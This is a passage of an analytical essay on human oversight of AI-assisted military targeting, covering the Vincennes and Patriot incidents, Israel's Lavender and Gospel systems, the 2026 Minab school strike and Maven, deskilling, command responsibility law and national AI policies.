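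The US Army provides an example of permissions that grow with performance. In April 2026 its Cyber Command began developing AI agents for a few jobs, such as data engineering, and it has since planned a cyber protection team made up entirely of agents. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) that people check the agents' work every day and retrain them where necessary. The command then considers which tasks an agent could do alone. As of October, a person was still in the loop for all the work.

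A commander can widen an agent's permissions much as they would give a new lieutenant more freedom, but retraining may change the agent more than experience changes the lieutenant. If staff examined one independent task a day and found no errors, they would need about 150 days to support a claim that the agent fails at most 2 per cent of the time. Retraining the agent in the fifth month could force them to start again. A cautious command would return a retrained agent to its earlier permissions until it had passed its old tests again, but operators might then put off needed corrections.

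## When reliance goes wrong, and who answers for it

Inquiries into mistaken attacks often find that people relied on something other than the machine, such as a colleague's reading of a screen, a rule written years earlier or an outdated file. This makes it hard to assign responsibility, because the person who fired may have had a minute to spot an error that someone else had months to avoid.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

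On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Writers often cite the case as an example of a crew rejecting correct data from a machine. Data in the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them and that its code belonged to an Iranian F-14 fighter.

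The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of this reading. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. But Fogarty did not find that the crew saw the correct altitude and chose to disbelieve it. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and depended on what people around him called out. Fogarty thought stress may have led some of them to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

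The equipment made this mistake easier to make. The large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from a small display and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He relied on people who had misreported the machine's data, which is neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion in the usual sense.

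### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot crews relied more directly on their machine. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing its crew of two. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot.

The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that label, which covered missiles from all over the world, were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had little chance to compare their picture with anyone else's. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had concentrated on generic threats, not on recognising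 false alarms.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, made a broader criticism of how Patriot operated. The Army had trained operators to trust the system's largely automatic software, an approach suited to a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq they faced nine ballistic missile attacks amid about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

These numbers make even very accurate software dangerous. If it mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, there would be 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so 82 per cent of alarms would be false. The error rate is invented, and many flights never came near a battery, but a crew deciding whether to believe an alarm would need to know how often alarms are false. They could not learn this from a test report showing that the software correctly identified 99.9 per cent of friendly aircraft.

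### Lavender and the Gospel, 2023–2024

No official inquiry has published an account of how Israel used its targeting software in Gaza. The main source is the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported in 2023 on the Gospel, which recommends buildings as targets, and in 2024 on Lavender, which marks people. His reports for +972 Magazine and Local Call are based on interviews with unnamed intelligence officers. Human Rights Watch (2026) has also documented Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza, some of which use AI.

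According to Abraham's sources, Lavender at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Commanders allowed its wide use after officers checked a sample and found that the software was right about 90 per cent of the time. The Israel Defense Forces replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict on the main point, which is how long that examination took. Some sources put it at 20 seconds, a figure Kahn and colleagues doubt.

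If Abraham's sources are right, lack of time is a poor excuse. One person would need about 206 hours to review 37,000 names at 20 seconds each. Spending half an hour on each name would take 18,500 hours. Fifty reviewers working eight hours a day could finish that in about 46 days. Some suspects would have moved by then, but a large intelligence service could do the work. If the list had a 10 per cent error rate, the longer reviews might have cleared as many as 3,700 people.

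An analyst does not need to understand an algorithm to find out whether a phone it marked now belongs to the suspect's brother. A critic quoted in Responsible Statecraft therefore goes too far in suggesting that thorough vetting may be impossible because people cannot trace how such systems reach their results.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. The fullest account of the American inquiry is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In it, unnamed officials involved in the inquiry describe a series of small failures rather than a single disastrous decision.

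The inquiry's findings have come out slowly. In early March, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* (Stewart and Ali) reported that investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a formal investigation under a general from outside US Central Command (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). In October, officials said the report was nearly complete, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

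| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The school was visibly separate from the neighbouring naval base by 2017 | Commercial satellite images show new walls and entrances, and by 2018 play markings |
| More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children | Press accounts; Iranian officials gave totals of 168 to 180, and Washington had confirmed none in March |
| Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school | Officials in the inquiry; UN investigators also hold the United States responsible, but Washington has not publicly accepted this |
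| Target records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Unnamed officials |
| An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main database | A Bloomberg report from June 2026 |
| The site went into Maven with other possible targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day | Unnamed people involved in the inquiry |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials; Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |

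The officials' account partly answers the early question of whether Maven nominated the school. If it is right, the software did not discover the site, because the records already had the wrong label for it. The officials do not make clear whether software or a person then put the school on the list for the first day.

The officials say some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, but they do not know why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. After the strike, the company added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target, according to a person familiar with the work. This suggests that Maven had no adequate check of this kind in February. The staff may have known what Maven did well but wrongly assumed that it also made such checks. An accuracy test would not have corrected that assumption.

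### How review becomes a formality

Before the attack on Iran, Washington demanded an overwhelming first day, and staff used Maven to do in several minutes much of the list-making that once took hours. The school had been separate from the base for almost nine years, and the United States set its own deadline by choosing the date of the attack.

The number of targets also matters, because the number of reviewers does not grow as fast as the number of recommendations. Hegseth had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. If that person had spent an hour on each of the first day's more than 1,000 targets and worked 12 hours a day, the review would have taken more than 83 days. Ten people would have needed more than eight. According to the officials, nobody from the team examined the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had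 left the team out of the planning. The officials could not say whether a review by the team would have caught the error.

More signatures are a weak substitute for having someone look at a recent picture of the target. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders may all do their jobs honestly and approve a target from the same outdated file, without adding any evidence that the building is a barracks.

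Rank makes objecting harder, partly because junior officers fear their superiors and partly because most objections may be mistaken. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 recommendations, one of which is wrong. The reviewer has an even chance of catching it, but also objects by mistake to 5 per cent of the good ones. On average, that produces about ten mistaken objections and half a justified one, so only about one objection in 21 is right. A busy colonel who hears these objections will learn to overrule them, and the reviewer will learn to stop making them. Both responses are sensible given their experience, but they let the wrong recommendation through.

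The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on the problem on 16 September 2026. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. The witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

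One way to test whether officers are really reviewing the software's recommendations is to count how many they reject. If they approve all of 1,000, either the software is extremely good or nobody is checking. An inspector could tell which by inserting a few files known to be wrong, well before any strike. A rejection rate above zero does not by itself show that officers are checking, because officers who know their rejections are being counted can reject a few targets at random.

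### Losing the skill to object

An officer who objects to a recommendation needs some idea of what a good one looks like. Officers have traditionally learned this as lieutenants and captains, by finding a building in photographs, tracing who uses it and defending the result to a sceptical superior. If software drafts every target file from 2027, a major reviewing those files in 2035 may never have drafted one.

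Direct evidence on officers is lacking. The nearest comes from medicine, where Inside Story describes deskilling as an unintended result of using AI to read scans. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues followed Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes may explain part of the fall. These doctors were also experienced and lost some of a skill they already had, whereas a young officer may never acquire a comparable skill.

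This can happen before a machine has replaced anyone. The Patriot crew, for example, had practised responding to threats but not recognising false ones. Exercises that reward crews only for engaging quickly will teach them to accept the software's label for a target.

A force could require each targeting officer to prepare some files by hand every month and compare them with the software's version. This takes time and will look wasteful whenever the software does better. Its purpose is to keep someone in the headquarters who would notice that a football pitch and painted walls are odd features for a naval barracks, and an officer can do that without beating the software on average.

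### People err without such software too

Defenders of targeting software reply that people made terrible mistakes without it. An article in Just Security lists several, including the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, among them an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car. The closest precedent for Minab is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The CIA had misidentified the building, and its databases and maps were out of date. An intelligence officer's doubts did not stop the attack. No AI was involved, and the CIA nominated only that one target in the campaign, so a high volume of targets didn't cause the mistake either.

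The reply is strong for Minab. A stale record could have led to the same strike in 2003, and a better tool might have prevented it by comparing the record with new images. But software can also add errors. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* describes a request for inquiries into Minab and an aborted operation to intercept a target. In the second case, Special Operations Command Pacific had distributed intelligence containing information that an AI may have invented. The senators relied on press reports, and nobody has publicly established either failure.

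Counting past disasters on each side will not settle the argument, because nobody knows how many strikes of each kind went right. A fair comparison would give two groups of similar officers the same archived target files, deadline and access to recent images, but give only one group the software. Judges who knew what each site actually was, but not which group had assessed it, would count the schools and clinics approved as targets and the military targets missed.

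The size of such a trial depends on how many of the files are wrong. If officers without software wrongly approved 1 per cent of ordinary files, and those with it 0.5 per cent, each group would need about 4,700 files for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The organisers could instead test officers mainly on files already known to be wrong, mixed with enough good ones to keep officers from becoming unusually careful. About 200 wrong files per group would then be enough to detect a fall from 20 to 10 per cent in the share that officers approve.

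Software that makes fewer errors per strike can still cause more total harm if it lets a force attack more targets. If officers attack 100 targets and 1 per cent are mistakes, they hit one wrong building. If software halves the error rate but lets them attack 1,000 targets, they hit five. Whether that is worse depends on what the extra 900 strikes achieved, for instance whether they shortened the war. A force should therefore publish both its error rate per strike and the total harm, which it can do only if it investigates its strikes.

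### What the law requires of a commander

Under the law of armed conflict, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. "Feasible" means what was practicable in the circumstances at the time, so a crew facing a missile has to check less than a headquarters choosing targets for next week. In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had failed in this duty in the strike at Minab and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime, but that is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

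Command responsibility is a separate rule about crimes committed by subordinates. Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, military commanders are criminally responsible for such crimes if the crimes resulted from their failure to control their forces properly, they knew or should have known of the crimes, and they failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or report them for investigation.

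Australia's version, section 268.115 of the Criminal Code, is narrower because it replaces "should have known" with recklessness, which in Australian law means being aware of a substantial risk and taking it without justification. Suppose operators deliberately approve strikes on people they have made no effort to identify, and their commander never looks at the logs showing 20 seconds per approval. A prosecutor at the international court could argue that the commander should have known, but an Australian prosecutor would have to show that the commander was aware of the risk, which is harder if the commander has avoided looking at the logs.

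Neither provision fits a machine controller well. Command responsibility depends on someone else having committed a crime, and most war crimes require intention or knowledge, which the law attributes only to people. If an autonomous ship fires on a ferry misidentified as a landing craft, there may be no crime by a subordinate for the commander to answer for. Prosecutors could still charge the commander directly for launching the ship, but they would have to prove that the commander had the required intention or knowledge.

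Accountability inside a force goes further than criminal law. Australian doctrine holds commanders accountable whatever they knew, so an officer who has committed no crime can still lose a command. States can also compensate victims' families. The United States paid US$61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, without accepting legal liability, but punished no one in the Vincennes crew. After the embassy bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike. Past practice therefore gives little reason to expect that an "accountable" commander will be punished for an honest mistake, whether or not a machine was involved.

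### National policies on human judgement

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack can be exempt from this review.

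The directive covers weapons but not programs that recommend targets. If a crew fired a Tomahawk at a site on a target list, the strike would raise no special question under the directive, even if software had compiled the whole list. To close this gap, the House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would order the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the analyst Bryan Clark called this a "big change". In October, negotiators from both houses were still working on a final bill.

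Broader American guidance on AI has less force than a directive. A 2021 memo sets out six tenets of responsible AI, including testing and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published answers from officials running ten projects, chosen from more than 300. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. But KIOS's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office responsible for teaching the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. Ten answers are too few to describe the whole Pentagon, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

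Australia published its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* in March 2026. Every AI capability must have an "accountable officer". The role passes to different people as the system moves from purchase to service, and Defence must document each transfer. Everyone else remains accountable for their own contribution. Defence must also review the legality of new weapons, including those that use AI. *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (Cyber Daily, 2026) reports these provisions, mostly in the policy's own words.

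The documented transfer would help in a case like Minab, where the software company, the keepers of the database and the targeting staff could each believe that someone else was checking the file's age. Investigators would at least have the name of the person responsible for each stage. But the officer accountable for a capability is not necessarily the commander who uses it in a particular operation, and the passages quoted don't settle what duties they have to each other. If the accountable officer knows that a model fails at dusk and the commander doesn't, the policy needs to make clear whether the officer had to warn the commander and whether the commander had to ask.

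Cyber Daily also says the Australian Defence Force plans for AI to support decisions while a person makes the final button press. That is the journalist's summary, not a quotation from the policy. Taken literally, it would rule out much of what the force expected of machine controllers in its own 2019 concept, such as jamming enemy radars at machine speed.

### Answering for a decision that nobody could examine

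Officials often respond to worries about speed by promising that a human commander will remain accountable. A commander can easily take the blame for a decision, but accountability may also mean explaining why the decision was right on the information available, which is harder because commanders cannot give reasons for a choice they never considered.

In each of the four cases, though, someone could have examined an earlier decision at leisure.

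| Case | Time for the last decision | Earlier decision open to examination |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes | Under four minutes | Leaving altitude off the large screens |
| Patriot and the Tornado | About one minute | Using very broad criteria for enemy missiles; deploying a battery without its communications equipment |
| Lavender | 20 seconds, in disputed accounts | Accepting a tool thought to be wrong about one person in ten |
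| Minab | Not public | Leaving the site's record unchanged; leaving out the team that checks for civilians |

A commander can therefore answer for an automatic shot if they examined the conditions under which the machine would fire, had honest test results for those conditions and could have refused to switch it on. Devitt's advance control directives rest on the same reasoning. It fails when the machine encounters a situation nobody tested, and the commander can then defend only the decision to take that risk.

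Landmines show the limits of this answer. An officer who lays a minefield can explain where and why they laid it, but cannot check who steps on a mine ten years later. Most countries, including Australia, decided that responsibility for laying mines was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines. Unlike a mine, a machine controller can stop when a person orders it to or a time limit expires. That makes the commander's answer more convincing, provided the command to stop still works under jamming.

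At a New Delhi conference in March 2026, Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, a deputy chief of the Indian Army, said that an officer who ignores a system's advice to strike may lose the opportunity and face questions about it later. If the officer follows the advice and the strike proves to be a mistake, there is no "moral buffer", because the officer cannot pass the responsibility to the system. According to The New Indian Express, Shinghal argued that commanders must therefore have enough time and awareness to decide, the power to override the machine, and the habit of asking what information it lacks. He gave the example of a system that detects movement and classifies it as enemy troops when it is actually civilians being evacuated.

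Blame will influence how officers resolve this dilemma. Let p again be the chance that the machine is right. An officer who cares only about avoiding blame will follow the advice when:

(1 − p) × blame for following bad advice < p × blame for ignoring good advice

Shinghal mentioned a system with 90 per cent accuracy, which he considered too dangerous to operate automatically. At that accuracy, an officer concerned only with avoiding blame would follow the machine unless the blame for a wrongful strike was more than nine times the blame for a missed target. At 99 per cent, it would have to be more than 99 times. The more accurate the machine is, the less reason such an officer has to question it. Most officers also care about not killing civilians, but an institution shouldn't rely on that to offset the incentives it creates.

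Australian doctrine may make the problem worse by judging a neglected opportunity more harshly than an honest error. That standard encourages a captain who has lost contact with headquarters to take the initiative, but an officer considering a recommendation to strike could reasonably read the same standard as advice to approve the strike.

Judging officers on their reasons would help more than judging them on results. The think tank CIGI, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, calls for records of the decisions that operators, commanders and legal advisers make, in a form that independent reviewers can use. Such a record could protect an officer who refused a strike because the latest photograph was two years old, even if the target later proved to be real. It could also help convict a commander who ordered 1,000 approvals in a day knowing that nobody could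 check them.

Commanders could also write down beforehand when an officer may ignore the system without justifying it, such as when nobody has checked the target's file within a year. At Minab, such a rule would have helped only if the file showed when someone had last looked at the site.
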